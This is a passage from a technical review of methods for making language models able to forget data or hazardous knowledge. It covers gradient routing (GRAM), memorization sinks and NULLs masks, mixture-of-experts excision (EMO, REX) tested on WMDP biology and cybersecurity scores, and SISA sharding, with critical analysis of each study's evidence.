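A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. With the auxiliary factor at 1, the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio for kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed domains stayed at about 0.7. The result at 5 billion parameters is therefore no evidence that GRAM becomes better than filtering at keeping knowledge as models grow. The researchers also trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

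### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

A biosecurity laboratory might need knowledge of both virology and cybersecurity. With GRAM, the developer can switch on several modules at once, even though training never used more than one at a time. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules in the 800-million-parameter model, the compute ratio for virology was 0.95, compared with 0.99 when only the virology module was on. The ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

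Adding all four LoRA adapters together did much more harm, lowering the ratio from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text. Each adapter had learned to correct the base model by itself, so their combined corrections may have interfered with one another. GRAM's core sometimes ran with a random module during training, which may have made it less sensitive to what the modules add. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation. With LoRA, a developer could train another adapter for each combination that customers need, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every new domain.

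GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general text, so their base models learned from the sensitive documents in it. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled text. After all four domains were removed, the compute ratio averaged across those domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 versus 0.99 for the other two.

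The likely reason is absorption, since a module that already specialises in virology can learn most of the content of unlabelled virology papers. But to achieve this result, the researchers had to change GRAM's design, reducing each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of the baseline's MLP, and the core MLP to 95%. A developer might therefore need to know roughly how reliable the labels are before choosing module sizes.

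### From predicting text to answering users

All these results measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction accuracy usually correlates with performance on practical tasks, but it doesn't show whether someone could still get useful help with a dangerous experiment. A model might predict virology papers poorly and still supply the few facts an attacker needs. Roland and colleagues did not test their models on questions such as those in WMDP.

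Roland and colleagues also did not turn any of the models into an assistant. Developers normally do this by training a pretrained model on instructions and examples of good answers, then adjusting it using human ratings. Some of those examples will involve biology or computer security, and if training on them updates the core, it could put back knowledge that GRAM had kept in a module. The researchers don't know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

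Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will.

Capable models might also work out missing knowledge from documents that a user supplies. On a forum where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues shared their results, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful in that case. Someone replied that it would, because an attacker would first have to find a large amount of virology text and pay for the model to process it. A developer who runs the model on its own servers could also notice such text in the prompt and step in before the model answers.

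## Can single documents be made removable, millions at a time?

GRAM divides sensitive knowledge into a few broad domains, and Roland and colleagues tested it with at most 20 removable topics. Many removal requests are much narrower. A newspaper may want a developer to remove one article from a model, or a person may object to a single page about them. If any training document could be the subject of such a request, the developer needs millions of removable parts.

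### One module per document

The obvious design gives every document its own module. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such a system, though it is meant for answering questions rather than deleting documents. The system trains a small LoRA adapter on each document. For each question, it finds the three most relevant documents and adds their adapters to the model.

With an 8-billion-parameter base model, each adapter has about 2.36 million parameters and takes up 4.72 megabytes. Giving each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles its own adapter would take about 14 trillion parameters, or 28 terabytes, nearly 1,800 times the size of the base model. The paper suggests making adapters only for popular documents, but the other documents would then have no adapter to delete.

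Separate modules also prevent joint learning, because an adapter trained on one article learns nothing from the rest. GRAM avoids this problem by training its core on general text that nobody will ask to remove. If every document may have to be removed, no such text exists. A base model trained on all the documents will keep some of their contents after the adapters are removed, but excluding the documents would leave it with no training data.

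With gradient routing, the rest of the network can come to depend on the neurons reserved for removal. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that this happens even when ordinary text never trains those neurons. To stop models from memorising repeated texts, the researchers let repeated stories update only one set of MLP neurons and all other stories update only the rest. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were deleted. Deleting the reserved neurons also did more damage the longer the model had trained.

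The network with two weights, y = a·x + b·x, shows how this can happen. Suppose training on a repeated story has brought b to 0.5. Training on other stories can change only a, and the correct output for them is 1 when x is 1. Since b already contributes 0.5, a stops at 0.5. Deleting b then leaves an output of 0.5, although a would have reached 1 without the repeated story.

### Memorization sinks

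Ghosal and colleagues' alternative changes which neurons take part in each prediction, rather than changing the gradients. In their small experiments, 70% of the neurons in every MLP were shared, meaning they were active on all text. The other 30% were "sinks". Each text's identifier determined which 30% of the sinks were active when the model trained on it, so a repeated text always used the same ones. Because each sink was usually off, the shared neurons had less chance to become dependent on it. An earlier version of the idea, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), confined the memorisation of individual images to chosen neurons in small image classifiers.

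Ghosal and colleagues trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 simple stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. An ordinary model memorised the 100 repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss close to 0. Deleting the whole pool from the model with sinks raised its loss on those stories to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. On new stories, the model was about as good as the ordinary one and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

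In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half, but not all, of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, so the shared neurons had still memorised something. The researchers always deleted all the sinks together, so they did not test whether a developer could remove one text and keep the others.

The method needs consistent identifiers. Changing up to 10% of them at random did little harm, but changing 50% left much of the memorised text outside the sinks. In the larger runs, each identifier was a hash, a number computed from a document's exact tokens. Two copies that differ by a single word would normally get different hashes and so use different sinks.

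### Why unique facts should settle in the sinks

Training on one text partly undoes what a network has memorised from another. This can happen to shared neurons throughout training, but to a sink only when it is active. A small example shows how this difference alone could sort facts.

Let s be a shared weight and t a sink weight. Both start at 0, and their sum should be 1 whenever the network reads a certain article. The learning rate is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. Suppose training on other documents halves s between readings of the article but leaves t unchanged.

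| Stage | Shared weight s | Sink weight t |
|---|---|---|
| After the first reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After other documents | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After the second reading | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| After other documents | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| After the seventh reading and other documents | 0.04 | 0.91 |

The sink retains its share of the correction from each reading, which leaves less error for the shared weight, s, to learn from. When a fact appears in many articles, s learns more of it, because each article has its own sink weight. The first article again raises s and its own sink weight to 0.5. By the second article, s already supplies half the answer, so s rises to 0.75 and the second sink weight only to 0.25. A third article raises s to 0.875. If other text doesn't erode the fact between articles, nearly all of it ends up in the shared weight.

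Sorting unique facts depends on repetition. In this example, if the model reads a document once and other documents then halve the shared weight, that weight still holds a quarter of the answer. Documents that a model reads only once or twice may therefore separate less cleanly.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified network with a single trainable layer. If a text appears k times in N training steps, its k appearances strengthen the memory and the other N − k steps weaken it. The sinks undergo only a fraction p of this weakening, where p is the share of other texts on which they are active. The researchers also tracked the loss on a story that appeared every 40 training steps. Late in training, an ordinary model repeatedly learned and forgot the story, while the model with sinks had a lower and steadier loss.

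*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) uses the same effect to store rare facts. Its memory parameters have four levels, and those at the deepest level are active 65,536 (16⁴) times less often than the main model's parameters. They therefore receive few updates, mostly from similar texts.

### A mask for every Wikipedia article

In June 2026, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan extended the design in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* so that a developer could switch off one source at a time. They call such models NULLs. A source can be a document, a publisher or a group of related documents, but the developer has to define it before training.

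The paper's main model has 1 billion parameters and treats each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every MLP has 500 shared neurons, which the paper calls the backbone, and 8,000 sinks. Each article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which selects 100 sinks for that article. A mask then sets the activations of all other sinks to zero and leaves the backbone and the selected sinks unchanged. The same title always gives the same selection, so the developer doesn't need to store the masks.

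There are about 10²³² ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, far more than the 6 million different masks needed. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so about 75,000 articles share each sink, and only the combination of sinks is specific to one article.

### Forgetting one article

Ghosal and colleagues trained this model on Wikipedia seven times over, about 32 billion tokens in all. To test what it knew, they had GPT-5 turn factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They then calculated a truth ratio for each question:

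truth ratio = typical probability per token of the correct answer / average of the same figure for the wrong answers.

The typical probability is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If a correct answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, its typical probability is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. If the wrong answers average 0.2, the truth ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1.

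To imitate removal, they replaced the article's mask with that of the most similar other article. They compared the results with a model retrained without the target article, and divided the facts into three groups:

- **Shared facts** appear in several articles. Their truth ratios barely changed when the researchers withheld the mask.
- **Unique facts** appear in one article, and the retrained model could not predict them. Withholding the mask sharply lowered their truth ratios, to about the level of the retrained model.
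- **Inferred facts** also appear in one article, but the retrained model predicted them anyway. They survived in the model with the withheld mask too.

Some knowledge from a withheld article remained because the model could infer it, so its presence isn't evidence of leakage. The researchers also tried two post-hoc unlearning methods on single articles. Both damaged the model's knowledge of facts in related articles about as fast as they removed those in the target article.

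Facts shared across documents survive removal, which is a disadvantage when the knowledge is dangerous. If a developer withholds one virology paper, the model loses only what that paper alone reports, while methods described in many papers stay in the backbone. To remove the whole subject, the developer would have to define all of virology as one source before training, much as GRAM does with its domains. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source defined in advance.

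The researchers also varied the number of sinks, using a quarter of Wikipedia. A smaller pool of sinks, with the same number active per article, made the model learn less from each article and slightly increased leakage into the backbone. Raising the number of active sinks per article from 50 to 250, with a pool that grew in proportion, raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 but had no consistent effect on what remained after they withheld the mask.

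The design had little measurable effect on the model's general ability. The table compares a NULLs model with an ordinary transformer of the same size on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% | about 25% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 64.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
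| SciQ (science) | 63.9% | 63.1% | 25% |

Both models scored close to chance on Winogrande, so that test could hardly have shown a loss in performance. The researchers have not trained substantially larger models, where a loss might be easier to see.

### Choosing the mask for a question

A user's question doesn't come with an article title, so the system has to choose a mask. Ghosal and colleagues propose averaging the model's internal vectors over each source's training text. The system would do the same for the prompt and activate the sinks of the source with the closest average. To withhold an article, the developer would exclude it from this search.

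When the researchers tested what the model knew with an article's sinks on, they supplied the correct mask themselves, so the results don't show how often the search would find it. The system also activates only one source's sinks at a time, so a model answering a question that compares two articles would have the unique facts of one at most. The researchers haven't turned a NULLs model into an assistant, and they say further training might need a special penalty to preserve the separation.

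### Withholding a mask and deleting weights

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen data on a model's parameters, from suppression of the model's outputs. Withholding a mask is not removal in this sense, because every weight keeps its value. Withholding the mask may still be enough if the developer runs the model on its own servers and users can't choose which mask is applied.

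Someone who has the weights and knows how the masks are generated could use a withheld article's title to switch its sinks back on, without any training. The developer could prevent this by adding a secret number to the seed. But an attacker with a few sentences from the article might still find a working mask, much as Csordás and colleagues trained masks to find the weights for a task. Ghosal and colleagues tested neither attack. They found that fine-tuning restored knowledge of the Harry Potter books no faster than it taught them to a model that had never trained on them, but the books' sinks stayed off in that test.

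The paper says that a developer can also remove a source permanently by zeroing the weights of its sinks, but it reports no experiment that does this. Zeroing one article's 100 sinks would also remove at least one sink from about 72% of all other articles, or more than 4 million. On average, each of the other articles would lose 1.25 of its 100 sinks, which might do little harm.

Each further deletion zeroes about 1.25% of the remaining sinks. After 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone, and the remaining 6 million articles would have about 50 working sinks each. Models trained with 50 active sinks per article had an average truth ratio of only about 1, and a model that loses half its sinks after training could do worse. After about 183 deletions, only a tenth of the pool would remain.

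A larger pool of sinks would slow this down. Keeping 90% of the sinks after deleting 1,000 articles would take about 950,000 sinks per layer instead of 8,000. The model's size would then depend on how many documents the developer expects to delete, but not on how many are in the training data.

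## Can hazardous knowledge be gathered into experts and cut out?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has dozens or hundreds of experts in each layer, and a developer can delete one without changing the weights of the others. If all of a model's knowledge of virology were in a few experts, a developer could remove it without any special training. Researchers have studied what the experts in ordinary MoE models learn, and whether training can make them specialize by subject.

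### What do ordinary experts learn?

Early studies disagreed about what experts specialise in. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), research on the open models Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routers respond mainly to individual tokens and syntax, while research on another open model, OLMoE, found experts that specialise in broad subjects. But Wang and colleagues, who developed EMO, cite the OLMoE research as evidence that experts specialise in low-level word patterns.

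The studies also measured specialisation in different ways. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), some early researchers compared which experts received tokens from each domain, while others excluded the top experts and measured how much performance fell. Specialisation on real text remains hard to measure.

Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, based on text that strongly activated each one, and then tested the descriptions on new examples. They concluded that a typical expert performs a narrow task. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting scientific documents. Although that expert works only on LaTeX, deleting it would not remove everything the model containing it knows about LaTeX.

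Other experts are active in almost every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the questions of the MMLU exam into nine domains and recorded the routing in three MoE models. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 71% of the routing weight, whatever the domain. Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. The researchers did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. They also recorded most of the routing at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam that token is probably the same in every subject, so they may have overestimated how much the domains share experts.

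Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at single neurons inside the experts. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code in different formats. For each group, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in every layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Individual neurons do specialise in kinds of text. Across six models, two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of the selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared only 15% to 24%.

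However, these neurons don't fill whole experts. For a typical group, 13% to 23% of the experts held more than their share of the neurons exclusive to that group. Those experts contained 66% to 83% of the exclusive neurons, along with neurons that other groups needed. Deleting those experts would leave between a sixth and a third of the exclusive neurons in the model and would damage its knowledge of other subjects.

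*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that routing should not be expected to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. DEMix, EMO and REX each add such an objective in a different way.

### Choosing experts by label or by document

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), a document's label determines which expert processes it. The label can be the document's source, such as a collection of medical papers or court opinions. Only one expert processes each token, so the model needs about as much computation as one with a single MLP per layer. To remove a domain, the developer deletes the only expert trained on text with that domain's label.

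DEMix did badly on the small topics in Roland and colleagues' children's stories, and it would do worse on a rarer domain. With the data they used for their larger models, a DEMix expert for virology would have to learn everything an MLP contributes, including grammar, from 0.25% as much text as the general expert gets.

EMO needs no domain labels. It assumes that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same subject, and makes them all choose from the same pool of experts. Let p_t(i) be the probability that the router gives to expert i for token t, and let T be the number of tokens in the document. The pool is

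D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) × sum over all tokens t of p_t(i).

For experts in the pool, the router rescales each token's probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new p_t(i) = p_t(i) / sum over experts j in D of p_t(j).

Experts outside the pool get a probability of 0. Each token then uses the k experts with the highest new probabilities.

Suppose a layer has four experts, d is 2, k is 1, and a document has three tokens with these probabilities:

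| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Experts A and B form the pool. An ordinary model would send token 2 to expert D, but EMO sends it to B, whose new probability is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn together to process a whole subject.

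Wang and colleagues' EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and 8 are active per token, including one that is always on. The size of the expert pool varied randomly between documents during training, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with any other.

EMO also needs a change to load balancing, a standard part of MoE training that penalises the router for overusing some experts. Developers often calculate this penalty over just a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts and so works against the shared pool. EMO calculates it over a much larger set of documents, so different documents can use different experts while each keeps to its own pool.

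### Keeping part of an EMO model

After training on a trillion tokens, the complete EMO model was about as good as an ordinary MoE model trained on the same data. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, and the ordinary model 42.4%. It was slightly worse on the other four sets of tests, including school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0% and the ordinary model 13.9%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a small part of EMO could handle one subject by itself. For each subject, they ran a few example questions through the model, kept the experts that the router favoured and discarded the rest. The table gives average MMLU accuracy for EMO and for a model trained as an ordinary MoE on a trillion tokens, then with document pools for a final 50 billion. Guessing would score 25%.

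| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

An ordinary MoE model lost more than 10 percentage points with 32 experts and about 15 points with 16 experts. Training with document pools from the start worked best, but even the short final phase produced some separation.

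EMO also groups text more by subject than the ordinary model does. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by their routing, the ordinary model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health and medicine, news reporting, and American politics. In both models, the early layers showed little division by subject.

These experiments show that a few experts are enough to handle a subject. To test removal, a developer must delete those experts and check that the remaining ones can't handle it too. Csordás and colleagues found that small networks could keep a skill after losing the weights that seemed to perform it, and a model could likewise keep its knowledge of a subject after losing these experts. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off biomedical experts where misuse is a risk, but only as a future direction. EMO's router also selects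 the experts in each pool, so a developer can't reserve experts for virology in advance and has to find them after training.

### How REX changes a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, add experts for hazardous knowledge to a model that has already finished training. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works in six steps:

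1. It counts how often the router selects each expert on forget data and on retain data. In every layer, it chooses the eight experts with the largest difference between the two.
2. It copies those eight experts, along with the router weights that select them, and weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. It trains the model on both kinds of data. Forget data can update only the new experts, retain data can update only the original experts, and both can update the router. The new experts are off when the model trains on retain data.
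4. During this training, two extra losses push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the original ones.
5. It deletes the new experts and their router weights, which Jin and colleagues call excision.
6. It applies a light version of RMU, the post-hoc unlearning method, to the remaining experts in three early layers.

Taking the difference in step 1 matters because the router selects some experts often for all kinds of text. Suppose it selects expert A for 40% of hazardous tokens and 39% of general ones, and selects expert B for 12% and 2%. Expert A processes more hazardous text, but REX copies B because B is more specific to that text.

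Weakening the originals in step 2 stops them from competing with their copies for hazardous tokens. Setting the originals to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

The gradient masks in step 3 resemble those of SGTM, but in a finished model the original experts already contain the hazardous knowledge. REX therefore relies on catastrophic forgetting, since the original experts keep training on general text but no longer receive updates from hazardous text. Attention heads, word embeddings and any MLP that is always active stay frozen, so this step can't remove knowledge stored in them.

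The two losses in step 4 control different aspects of routing. Let z be the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For two of the three models tested, the mass loss is proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) on forget data and max(0, z − 0.02) on retain data.

It therefore has no effect once the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on ordinary text. But a new expert could still be active on many ordinary tokens with a very small weight each time. The rank loss discourages this. Let s be the router's score for the lowest-ranked original expert that would still make the selection, and h the highest score of any new expert. On retain data, the rank loss is proportional to the average of

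max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)).

If s is 1.00 and h is 0.95, the expression equals 0.05. It reaches zero when h falls to 0.90. At that point, the new expert is safely outside the selection.

The word "relocating" is misleading for most of the experiments. In four of the six settings, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so these experts remained nearly exact copies of the originals. REX then trained only the router and the original experts, which was meant to make the originals forget the knowledge copied into the new ones.

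### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, removing either biology or cybersecurity knowledge. These are full-scale open models, far larger than those used to test gradient routing, SGTM or GRAM. In each layer, the router chooses among 256 experts in the first two models and 128 in Gemma. The forget data came from the text collections published with WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the retain data came from educational web pages. Steps 3 and 4 used about 210 to 270 million tokens for biology but only 9 to 12 million for cybersecurity, which had much less forget data.

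The table compares the original models with the models after all six steps. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Model and domain | WMDP, original | WMDP, after REX | MMLU, original | MMLU, after REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
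| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 71.9% |

The researchers also ran nine post-hoc unlearning methods on the same data and excluded those that ruined the model. REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings and came within 5 points of the lowest in the other three. But it did not always damage the model less than the other methods did. On Qwen3.5 and biology, a separately tuned version of RMU kept MMLU at 82.4%, though it left the WMDP score at 44.1%, higher than REX did.

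Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in score after removing biology. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on these subjects dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity did similar damage to computer science, where Qwen3.5 fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. This drop has little effect on the overall MMLU score because computer science makes up only 3% of the questions. REX therefore removed a broad range of related knowledge along with the hazardous material, including knowledge that students and ordinary programmers use.

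When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, the model also got worse at an unrelated task, with its score on school mathematics problems falling from 71.4% to 53.6%.

### How much does excision remove?

RMU can lower a WMDP score by itself, so the final scores don't show how much of the removal came from deleting experts. Jin and colleagues measured the models at each stage and also applied the same RMU cleanup directly to the original models. The table gives the WMDP scores.

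| Model and domain | Before excision | After excision | After excision and cleanup | Cleanup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.8% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 79.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.2% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 57.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 30.9% |
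| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 49.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 30.9% |

Excision alone left every model with much of its hazardous knowledge. On Gemma 4, it lowered the score by only 1.5 points on cybersecurity and 6.0 on biology. The cleanup accounted for more than half of the total drop in score in all six settings. The full method lowered final scores by 4 to 15 points more than cleanup alone on biology, and by 1.5 to 5 points more on cybersecurity.

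The paper nevertheless reports that excision lowers Qwen3.5's biology score by 48.4 points. The researchers got this figure by reattaching the new experts to the model after the cleanup, which raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the new experts store the knowledge. Deleting the same experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points, because the rest of the model could still answer many of the questions.

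The reattachment result has another possible explanation. The cleanup changes experts in just three layers, where it disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces. With the new experts back in place, the router can send most of this text around the disrupted experts. Later layers, which the cleanup never changed, could then use knowledge they had kept. Researchers could test this by reattaching the new experts in only those three layers. If the score recovered, the new experts would mainly be providing a way around the damage.

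Excision may still contribute more than the scores at this stage suggest. When the researchers trained the models further, hazardous knowledge returned more slowly with REX than with the other methods.

### Did training move the knowledge?

To check whether deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect, Jin and colleagues deleted randomly chosen original experts from the Intern-S2 biology model and kept the new ones. Across five repeats, the WMDP score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% before deletion, whereas deleting the new experts had lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. The new experts therefore matter far more for biology than most experts do.

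This control doesn't show that REX's training made the new experts important. They began as copies of the eight experts most specific to biology, and in this model REX had reduced the originals to half strength. Deleting the copies leaves only the weakened originals, which could lower the score even without any training. A stricter test would copy and weaken the same experts, skip steps 3 and 4, and then delete the copies.

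The routing changed as intended. Before training, the new experts received 17–27% of the routing weight on biology text because they were copies of experts that such text already used. Training raised this share to 65–76%. For cybersecurity text, the share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The share on general text stayed much lower, but it reached 20% in the Intern-S2 biology model, ten times the target.

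Jin and colleagues also retrained the Intern-S2 biology model without some parts of the method. The table gives WMDP scores from before the cleanup, when the original model scored 83.4%.

| Training | Before excision | After excision | Removed by excision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |
| Masks, with new experts off on retain data | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
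| Masks and routing losses | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
| Full method | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |

The full method left the least hazardous knowledge after excision, which the researchers take as evidence that all its parts help move knowledge out of the original experts. But excision removed slightly more knowledge when the model was trained with gradient masks alone. The full method scored lower after excision because it already scored lower before, with the new experts still attached. Its additional parts seem to have made the whole model forget some biology rather than moved more of it into the removable experts. Each version was also trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

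Such forgetting is a problem for approved users, who are supposed to receive the complete model with the new experts attached. After the cleanup, the complete Intern-S2 model scored 61.9% on WMDP biology, 21.5 points below the original. Qwen3.5 lost 2.4 points on biology and 11.1 on cybersecurity. Further fine-tuning recovered most of these losses, leaving the complete models 2 to 6 points below originals that had received the same fine-tuning.

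## Can data owners withdraw what they contributed?

Excision left much of the hazardous knowledge in REX's models because the remaining experts had already learned it during ordinary training. If only one part of a system had ever trained on a given set of data, deleting that part would completely remove the data's influence, with no need for a benchmark to confirm it. This isolation would suit hospitals, publishers and other data owners who want to contribute to a model now but be able to withdraw their data later.

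### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set the standard for single records that Liu, Liu and Stone later set for whole tasks: after deletion, the system should be statistically the same as if it had never had the record. Bourtoule and colleagues call their method SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one.
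2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer removes it and retrains only the model for its shard.

Suppose a company has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000. One deletion request then means retraining on 50,000 records instead of a million. If the company collects several requests and handles them together, they will usually fall in different shards. The chance that K random requests all miss a particular shard is (1 − 1/S)^K, where S is the number of shards, so the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

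1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

| Requests handled together | Share retrained, 20 shards | Share retrained, 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |

Splitting the data into 20 shards saves almost no retraining when there are 60 removal requests. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping once requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

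Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The model for a shard trains first on one slice of its data, then on the first two slices, and so on, and the developer stores a copy of the weights before adding each slice. With five slices, the stages process 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 slices of data, or 15 in total. If the record to be deleted is in the fourth slice, the developer restarts from the copy made after the third stage and repeats the last two stages, which process 4 + 5 = 9 of the 15. Averaged over all five slices the record could be in, the developer repeats 11 of the 15. This average never falls below two thirds of the total, however many slices there are.

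More shards reduce the computation needed for deletion, but each model then learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by retraining everything, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. With more than 20 shards, it fell by over 5 points even on simple tasks like these.

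ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. Splitting it into twenty shards leaves each model with only about 64 photographs per class. Handling 39 deletion requests was just 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right class was among the system's top five guesses, fell by 19 points. Starting every model from the same pretrained network reduced such drops in accuracy, to under 1 point in a test on CIFAR-100 with ten shards. However, the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, because deleting a record from the pretrained network's training data would still require retraining that network.

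The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without reacting to the trained models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend the guarantee to people who do react, by drawing the shards independently of one another. The public also has to trust the company to follow the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest the company could publish its code or let a regulator audit it, since nobody can measure one record's influence by inspecting the weights.

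SISA remains mostly a method for small models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops it on convolutional image networks, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions it as an inspiration for future designs.

Bourtoule and colleagues also tried putting the records that people were most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. If an owner is likely to withdraw everything at once, the developer can train a separate model on that owner's data, so that withdrawal requires no retraining.

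### A separate language model for each domain

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained a complete language model for each domain, such as legal or scientific text. These models share no parameters, unlike DEMix models, which share their attention layers between domains. Each model starts as a copy of the same "seed" model, trained on a general corpus, and then trains only on its own domain.

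The system predicts each token by combining the models' predictions, weighted by an estimate of how well each model fits the text so far. Suppose a legal and a medical model start with equal weight, and the legal model gave the text so far four times the probability that the medical model did. By Bayes' rule, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the legal model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and the medical model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

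With eight domains and 1.3 billion parameters per model, the combined system reached a perplexity of 13.0 on those domains (lower is better). An ordinary model with the same number of training updates reached 14.2. When Li and colleagues divided the data at random instead of by domain, perplexity rose to 17.4. These results suggest that SISA's random shards may work poorly for language modelling, and that training separate models may work well for owners whose data forms a natural domain.

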